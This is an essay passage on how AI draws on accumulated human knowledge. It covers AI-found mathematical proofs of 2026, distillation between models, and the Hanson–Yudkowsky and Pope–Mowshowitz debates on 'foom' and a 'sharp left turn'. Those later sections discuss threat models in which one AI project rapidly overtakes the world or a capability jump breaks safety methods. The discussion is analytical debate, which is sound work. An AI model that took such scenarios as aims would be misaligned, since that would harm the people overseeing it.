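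Yuen also says that he tried an older model, GPT-5.5, on the problem a month earlier and it didn't get far. The published mathematics can hardly have changed in that time. His trial may have been much shorter than OpenAI's, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the ability to search the same accumulated knowledge matters a good deal. Mathematicians had also had access to that knowledge for ten years. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that the company had tried the newer model on other major problems without success.

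In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The model proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement. Kakaes writes in *Transformation* that the effort used 10,000 AI agents and that a long research programme had made the result possible.

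Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa, did much of the work in that programme. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) describes Córdoba's years of steadily better results, some with Martínez Zoroa, then his doctoral student. In RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), the Spanish side says the method is theirs, and OpenAI has since acknowledged their contribution. Part of the dispute, as with Claude's enzyme, is whether OpenAI had access to unpublished work. Either way, the week of computing followed years of human research on the method.

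### A counterexample in five pages

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1930s. The sources of the proof are unusually easy to trace.

The problem is about ℓ², the space of infinite lists of complex numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂, …) for which |*x*₁|² + |*x*₂|² + … is finite. It is the standard example of a Hilbert space, a space in which vectors have both lengths and angles. An operator *T* turns each list into another, respects addition and scaling, and is bounded if it never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if *T* never moves anything out of it. For example, one operator shifts every entry along and puts a zero in front:

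(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) → (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

Shifting a list that begins with zero gives another list that begins with zero, so these lists form an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero list alone and the whole space. A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence in it.

In spaces with a finite number of dimensions (two or more), the answer is yes. To get a no in ℓ², someone had to find an operator that traps nothing. Take any list *x* except zero and form *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on. The combinations of these lists, together with their limits, always make a closed invariant subspace, so for a counterexample they have to fill the whole space. That is, for every nonzero *x*, every target *y* and every tolerance *ε* > 0, there must be a polynomial *p* for which

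‖*p*(*T*)*x* − *y*‖ < *ε*.

Earlier mathematicians had narrowed the search for a counterexample by ruling out some classes of operators. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that compact operators, which in a sense resemble finite ones, always have invariant subspaces. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to nearly all operators that commute with a compact one (the two can be applied in either order with the same result).

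In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that an operator on a Banach space can have no closed invariant subspace except zero and the whole space, much as birds showed that flight was possible. Banach spaces have lengths but not necessarily angles. Read's 1985 example was on the space of infinite lists of numbers whose absolute values have a finite sum. These results didn't settle the question for Hilbert spaces, whose stricter geometry leaves less freedom in choosing how to measure length.

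The written record also contained wrong leads. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, then withdrew it when others found a gap. Enflo and Charles Neville each claimed a proof of the same result in 2023. In the Lille wheel experiments, people often repeated a misleading theory they had read. Claude could easily have followed these mathematicians and looked for a proof.

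The debt that the paper acknowledges is much more recent. On 5 November, while it was working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an OpenAI result of October. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which no operator that commutes with *T* can move anything out of. An operator with none of these can still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI's problem was easier. The OpenAI construction builds an operator from blocks and keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with *T*. If a projection *P* commutes with *T*, then

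*T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*),

so *T* never takes anything out of the part of the space that *P* projects onto. That part is therefore an invariant subspace. This did no harm to OpenAI's result, because some other operator that commutes with *T* could still move things out of it. But no construction with such projections could answer the harder question.

Claude kept the idea of blocks and changed how they fit together. Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains that the operator is the limit of a series of operators built from larger and larger finite blocks, each of which is nilpotent, meaning that applying it enough times gives zero. Claude used copies of the same block and joined them with small disturbances. If it had used a single finite block with zeros everywhere else, the limit would have been compact, and Aronszajn and Smith's theorem would have applied to it. The operator at each stage may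 still have invariant subspaces, but the proof shows by contradiction that none survives in the limit.

Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, likewise credits OpenAI with the general idea of the blocks and Claude with a new way of making them interact. Like Watt's condenser, the new coupling removed a limit that adjusting the existing parts could not have overcome.

An internal research model found the proof on 14 November, nine days after reading the OpenAI construction. Anthropic's researchers then checked the argument and helped improve the wording. People had only had the block construction for a few weeks, so the nine days should not be compared with the decades they had spent on the problem. Someone else might have found the same coupling by Christmas. The proof was still a real contribution that was not already in the written record.

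Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran it with three separate checkers and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The release has 3,753 lines of Lean, but the proof depends on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items. Nearly all of these must come from Lean itself and from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that people have built over years. The inherited share is even larger than in the Java projects.

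The audit also mentions the mathematician Cătălin Badea's walkthrough of the construction, so others can now learn and reuse the method.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can read

The origin of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to identify. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began in an easier setting and steered the search towards one where two ideas might combine. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

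By that account, both made separate contributions, and the human's included choosing where to look. But the proof has no ordinary paper whose references would show which earlier results it relied on. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

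The proof adds to the stock of knowledge because mathematicians can now rely on the result. As with the Hadza bow, knowledge can be useful even when nobody fully understands it. But mathematicians may not be able to learn from the proof's methods, since anyone who wants to extend a method, as Claude extended OpenAI's blocks, first has to find it among 17 million lines.

### Models that learn from other models

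Claude got the block construction by reading it, but models also inherit from one another more directly. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If they can see the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to reduce

−Σ *q* log *p*,

where *q* is the teacher's probability for each possible token and *p* is the student's. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search in the same way. Suppose a sentence continues with "river", and the teacher gives "river" 70%, "stream" 20% and "piano" almost nothing. The student learns that "stream" would have been nearly as good, which it couldn't have learned from the sentence alone. A company that pays to use a rival's model usually sees only the text of its answers, but it can still train on these as if they were human writing, and they may include worked solutions that no person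 ever wrote down.

A comparison of two models trained on old text suggests how much learning from a modern model's answers can help. GPT-1900 learned to answer questions by training on such answers, while TypewriterLM learned from old documents. When Luo and colleagues compared their answers, GPT-1900 won 53.5% of the time against the better version of TypewriterLM, despite having less than half as many parameters. The two models differ in other ways, and the judge was a modern model, which may have favored answers that sounded like its own.

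Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, accounts for a disputed share of Chinese models' progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models without permission. The technique is standard, and developers also use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

American companies have a reason to emphasise distillation by their rivals, and Chinese companies have a reason to play it down. A student model can catch up quickly because somebody else has already paid to train its teacher. But Chinese companies still need chips, engineers and training methods of their own to use the teacher's answers, and copying a teacher doesn't by itself put the student ahead. So distillation is more likely to be part of the explanation than all of it. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the same model trained with and without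 outputs from American models.

### Where the models are fast

Language models draw on far more accumulated knowledge than any human designer can, since no person could read even TypewriterLM's small corpus. In mathematics they also add to that knowledge quickly, and some of their results had been sought by specialists for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only retrieve and rearrange. It also counts against the strong form of the reply from culture, since at least one problem was solved when the model improved and the stock of knowledge barely changed. But the moderate form fits well, because Yuen's paper, the Spanish work on fluids and the October blocks each supplied a large part of a solution before the final step.

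Models may not be this fast at every task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Lean can check a proof automatically, so a model searching for one has the same advantages as a program learning Go. But no program can check within seconds whether people will want a new kind of farm tool.

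The Riemann hypothesis involved both kinds of task. Alpöge could use the checkers to find out whether the proof was valid, but not whether another mathematician could follow it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

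## How the comparison with natural selection changes

The proof for the invariant subspace problem took nine days or about ninety years, depending on what we count. How fast designers are relative to natural selection depends on the same choice. We can compare selection with a lone designer who inherits no knowledge, with a designer who starts from a stock of knowledge, or with a whole culture, including the years it took to build that stock.

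### Three versions of the claim

Popular history often credits inventions to lone designers, an idea historians call "the myth of the heroic inventor", as Henrich notes in *What Makes Us Smart* (2023). People can make simple things quickly without instruction. In the puzzle-box experiment, some made a cutting tool within half an hour, far faster than any animal could evolve a claw. But Franklin's men couldn't work out how to live in the Arctic in two years, and nobody in any of the cases made something with a hundred interdependent parts from nothing. AlphaGo Zero comes closest, but people had spent decades developing its learning methods. So a lone designer is faster than selection at making simple tools, but we have no example of one making a complex machine.

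Yudkowsky's example of an afternoon of programming involves a designer who already has a stock of cultural knowledge, and the claim that designers are faster than selection holds up well there. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in a year, and Watt and a few partners doubled the efficiency of the best steam engine in about six. Selection needs far longer to produce anything comparable. But the speed doesn't show that insight was the main cause, because the same people would have made no progress without that knowledge. Insight may still have been important, since a small number of leaps produced roughly 40% of the improvement in the MATLAB contests.

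When we compare a whole culture with natural selection, we have to count the time the culture took to develop. Hominins were flaking stone 3.3 million years ago, and cells are about 3.8 billion years old according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), so culture has had about a thousandth of the time. It's hard to say which has achieved more per year, since people have made telescopes and jet engines, but biotechnologists still take their cells ready-made from nature. Perreault's measurements are a better guide. He found that artefacts changed about fifty times as much per generation as bones and teeth, so human populations change their artefacts faster than selection changes bodies. That could be true even if every individual contribution were tiny, so this version of the claim doesn't settle the dispute about insight.

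### Counting the time spent on the stock

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a programmer takes an afternoon, about one two-thousandth of a year, to design a machine with 100 parts, 95 of which already existed. Suppose also that people spent 10,000 years building the stock that supplied those 95 parts, and that natural selection needs 10 million years to evolve something with 100 parts.

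| What we count (invented numbers) | Parts per year | Speed compared with selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 parts, one afternoon | 200,000 | 20 billion times |
| The 5 new parts, one afternoon | 10,000 | 1 billion times |
| All 100 parts, afternoon plus 10,000 years | 0.01 | 1,000 times |

The last row charges one machine with the whole 10,000 years, which is too harsh, because people use the same stock for many machines. If the stock took *S* years and people then design *k* machines in turn, each with *n* parts and each taking *t* years, the average rate is

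*kn* / (*S* + *kt*).

For a single machine, *S* is so much larger than *t* that designing it in an hour instead of an afternoon makes almost no difference to the average rate. But after 20 million machines, people have spent as much time designing machines as building the stock of knowledge, and the average has risen to half the rate in the first row.

We should also count the history behind natural selection. At the start of its 10 million years, selection already had organisms with cells, muscles and nerves to work on. If we count all 3.8 billion years of life, just as we counted 10,000 years for the culture, the culture is 380,000 times as fast as selection instead of 1,000 times. Counting the history on only one side can make the gap look much larger or smaller than it is.

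### The gene pool is also a stock

Natural selection usually makes small changes to the genes a population already has, its gene pool, much as the Cornish engineers made small changes to existing engines. Our ability to tell red from green, for example, depends on a spare copy of a gene for a light-sensitive pigment. The two copies came to differ slightly, so their pigments respond to different colours, but the eye and nearly all of the pigment's design already existed. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* says that "the gene pool feeds on its own complexity", because each adaptation makes others possible.

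Having a stock of accumulated knowledge can't by itself explain why designers are fast, because natural selection has had its own stock for billions of years and is still slow. Design and selection differ in how they add to their stocks and how quickly they do it.

Yudkowsky gave a rough limit on selection's speed in a live debate with Hanson. Suppose two parents have sixteen children and the population stays the same size. On average, only two of the sixteen leave descendants, so selection can halve the group three times, which gives

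log₂(16 / 2) = 3 bits of information per generation.

With four children, selection can gain one bit of information per generation. Another argument allows selection to go faster, but many deaths are accidents and carry no information about which genes are better. Specifying one of the rolling wheel's 20,736 settings takes about 14 bits. At three bits a generation, selection would need five generations to settle on one, whereas a student could write it on a slip of paper for the next student. The slip of paper doesn't help anyone find a good setting in the first place, though.

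People also have advantages over natural selection in finding improvements. They can reject a bad design by thinking about it, and they can accept a design that works worse at first if they expect it to work better later. Someone who learns a technique at forty can teach it the same day, whereas animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. Some of these advantages come from the individual brain and some from social learning, so we still need to know which of them made the human stock of knowledge grow so fast.

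### Content and architecture

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in blog posts in 2008 and in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. They mainly argued about whether one small AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks, which Yudkowsky called "foom". The answer depends partly on whether a mind's power comes mostly from content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies it has picked up, or mostly from architecture, the basic structure that allows it to learn and think.

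Hanson thought content mattered far more, and he compared a mind to a city. A planner could lay out a better New York in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mainly for what its inhabitants do. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team's ideas turned out to be right, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a large lead over others. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

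In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written just after the live debate, Hanson argues that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but he thinks culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough supporting features, such as language and free hands, after which the benefits grow rapidly. If so, humans could have far surpassed chimpanzees without any big improvement in brain architecture.

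Yudkowsky replied that content is useless to a brain that can't use it. He had already made this point about chimpanzees told to test their ideas by experiment. In the debate he added the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (he called it a chimpanzee) that picked up human skills by watching researchers teach its mother. Kanzi learned a remarkable amount but never did any science. Yet human and chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas, and the roughly five million years since their ancestors split is too little time for selection to build much new brain machinery. Yudkowsky thought a small change in brain architecture let humans produce in hours the kind of content that had once taken millions of years.

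Hanson answered that most animals can't work in human society because they won't take orders, and that chimpanzees could do many jobs if they did. That may explain why chimpanzees don't work as laboratory assistants, but it only weakly explains why none has made a scientific discovery.

The two positions can be combined, because the brain and the culture are both necessary. Kanzi grew up around human culture but didn't have the brain to use most of it, while Franklin's men had the brain but not the local culture. Neither case shows how much a better brain than ours could do with the same culture, which was the main disagreement about AI.

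Each man also described conditions under which the other would be right. Yudkowsky accepted that foom could not happen if no machine could think better or faster than a brain, or produce new content faster than civilisation had. Hanson accepted that a sudden lead was possible if someone learned to copy a whole human brain into a computer. The copy would bring all of the brain's content with it, but only if it were correct, because an almost correct copy would be useless.

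Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted very well how AI would get its content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recalls that Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff wrote human knowledge into a computer by hand. AI did come to depend on a huge amount of human content, as Hanson expected, but it got that content by training on text. Yudkowsky was closer on this point, since he imagined an AI that would read the internet and absorb what it needed. But he expected a single team with a few key insights to build it, whereas several large companies have improved their models over years.

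### Luck, intelligence and the cultural ratchet

The blogger Alexander Kruel thought that Yudkowsky and others exaggerated the difference between intelligence and evolution. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011), Kruel grants that intelligence can pursue a goal, think ahead, borrow solutions and jump over gaps that would stop selection. But he thinks both processes depend on luck for anything truly new, because nobody can aim at a discovery they can't yet imagine. He says even Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had prepared the way. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) adds the example of Benoît Mandelbrot, who studied fractals without knowing that film-makers would use them to draw landscapes. It concludes that important discoveries take "a whole society of minds" trying many unpromising routes at once.

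If this is right, a more intelligent designer won't necessarily make discoveries faster, because the remaining ones may be farther apart. A commenter on Kruel's essay objects that much innovation is engineering based on known physical laws, and Watt's account of his condenser supports this. Kruel also offered as evidence that no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, but AlphaZero did so in 2017. His argument is stronger for problems like Mandelbrot's, where nobody knew what the result would be useful for.

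The philosopher Neil Levy applied the cultural niche hypothesis to AI. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), he criticises what he calls the Martian model, after a film in which a stranded astronaut survives by using his knowledge of science. He compares Franklin's expedition with that of the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters on the same island about fifty years later and survived because the local Inuit taught him many of the skills he needed. Levy also describes an experiment in which an adult used a rake, teeth down, to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and got more sweets, while children tended to copy the adult. Levy takes this to show how heavily people rely on imitation, even when a little thought would do better.

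Levy concludes that a highly intelligent AI without culture might be less powerful than people fear. He sees no reason AIs couldn't have culture, though, and if they did, each generation might improve on the last through a "cultural ratchet". He expects them to benefit from keeping humans around, because groups reason better when their members disagree. But he admits that AIs might instead simulate that diversity, or might not need culture at all.

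Language models have made Levy's first case less relevant, because they start with a great deal of human culture. His point about diversity still matters. In the experiment with coloured plants, almost everyone had the same wrong idea, so copying the best performer didn't help. A thousand copies of one model may have the same problem.

### Pope's estimate

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope tries to calculate how much culture speeds things up. Pope starts from the same point as Yudkowsky, that most of what an animal learns dies with it. Humans also lose most of what they learn, but they pass some of it on.

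To put a number on this, he assumes that a brain makes two small updates every second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates per person, which he rounds to 1.2 billion. In the same 20 years, selection takes one step. If people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, the next generation still receives the equivalent of over 100,000 updates, so culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He regards this as conservative, because he thinks a brain update probably achieves more than one generation of selection.

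The multiplication is correct, but it treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equal amounts of progress, and nobody knows how to compare them. Most of what people learn is also already known to others. Millions of children in each generation learn the same language without adding to the stock of knowledge, so only the new part of what people pass on should count. To get Perreault's factor of fifty, people would have to pass on about one part in 25 million of what they learn. His figure is for changes in size, so it doesn't refute Pope's, but it shows how much the answer depends on a number that Pope had to guess.

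Pope uses the estimate to argue against a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in the range of an AI's abilities that also breaks the methods used to keep it safe. People who expect one often cite a similar jump in human abilities, long after selection had built the brain. Pope replies that the human jump happened because nearly everything that brains learned had been going to waste, and culture suddenly stopped this. AI developers don't train billions of learners and then delete what they learned, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope does think AI could advance very quickly in other ways, such as AIs doing AI research or collecting their own training data.

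### Did animals really waste what they learned?

Many animals pass on some of what they have learned to young that copy them, and beavers also inherit dams. Since this is so useful, we might expect evolution to have made use of it long before humans appeared. Something else may then have started the human jump, such as language, fire, or culture itself becoming complex enough to evolve. An animal could be well able to learn from its parents and still lack the one discovery that made doing so worthwhile.

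Pope answers that the animals' channels are saturated, meaning that they already carry as much as they can. If parents can pass on only ten useful habits, the thousandth generation starts with ten, as the second did, so learning from parents gives every generation a fixed advantage. If each generation of people instead passes on everything it received plus one new habit, the thousandth generation inherits about a thousand.

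The idea of a saturated channel fits the Oldowan well if its makers learned from one another, because their tools hardly improved in over a million years. Henrich's model of Tasmania shows how a channel could become saturated, with copying losses canceling out the gains from the best learners. But saturation doesn't explain what raised the channel's limit in humans. It could have been larger groups, better teaching or a better brain, and a better brain would partly support Yudkowsky's side of the argument.

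The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised different objections in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He thinks AIs that do AI research would be much like humans working out how to train other humans, and AIs that gather their own data much like parents preparing lessons for their children. Pope credits these same mechanisms with the human jump. An AI researcher as good as a human would also be faster and could be copied many times, so Mowshowitz sees no reason to rule out a speed-up of several orders of magnitude.

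He also objects to dismissing human history altogether. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would have taken that as a sign that AI would be gradual too, so the actual jump must count for something. In his long reply, Pope puts the question in terms of probabilities. Human history changes the odds that minds have a general tendency to jump by the factor

*P*(human jump, given the tendency) / *P*(human jump, given no tendency).

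Suppose we start with even odds that the tendency exists. If a jump was certain with the tendency and had a one in ten chance without it, observing the jump raises the odds to ten to one. But if culture would have caused the human jump anyway, both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds stay roughly even.

The logic is sound, but it applies fully only if we are sure Pope has explained the human jump correctly. Researchers still disagree about the roles of brains, language and population in that jump, so human history is probably weak evidence about AI, but not worthless.

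### What each side expects of AI

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of progress into years or months. Whether that happens depends on how much AI relies on accumulated human knowledge and how quickly it can add to that knowledge.

Almost everyone agrees that accumulated cultural knowledge gave language models a head start. Even the self-taught programming model in *Absolute Zero* (2025) had this head start, and the networks that Cowsik and colleagues started from nothing in 2026 learned no facts about the world. The head start explains why AI didn't need a million years to catch up with human knowledge, but not how fast AI will advance afterwards.

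Some people expect the stock of cultural knowledge to also be a limit. If models only rearrange what people have written, as Farrell and colleagues suggested in 2025, the models should slow down when they run out of material. The new mathematics of 2026 is evidence against this, but the models trained only on old text are still too weak to provide a conclusive test.

Pope's reply to Mowshowitz suggests a different limit. A model can improve without new human text by making many attempts and training on the best ones. This can continue as long as the method for picking the best attempts really favours better work, so Pope expects it to go much further in chess and formal proofs than in science or engineering. The gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan saw in November 2026 between verifiable and open-ended tasks fits this explanation.

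Faster thinking may not help much where checking is slow. Yudkowsky calculated in 2011 that a mind running a million times as fast as a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson replied that people had owned fast computers for decades without much effect on economic growth, because innovation depends more on having good ideas and trying them in the right places.

Other people expect AI to speed up because its copies can share what they learn. The enzyme search and the translation of Bun in 2026 show that copies can divide up a job, which isn't quite the same as each copy learning from all the others. Developers can sometimes combine what two models have learned by averaging their internal settings, but a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that this only works if the models shared the early part of their training. Copies of one model easily meet that requirement,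 but it is a serious obstacle to combining models from rival companies.

Rivals can still learn from each other through distillation and published results, as Claude did from OpenAI's block construction. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to a single project leaving all the others behind. But Claude's proof came from an internal research model, so competitors could read the proof without getting access to the model that found it.

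Hanson still expects a large change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later forecast that, sometime in the next few centuries, the world economy will go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years as it does now. He expects the whole economy to speed up together, since a single innovation is usually tiny compared with the economy.

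A large supply of AI researchers might have less effect than their numbers suggest. If other fields resemble the chip industry that Bloom and colleagues studied, some of the extra effort would go into solving harder problems. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* also raises the possibility that rapid progress could make research unprofitable. Companies pay for research because a patent or a trade secret gives them a temporary monopoly on the result. If AI produced a better version every week, a company might not have time to earn back the cost of the previous one.
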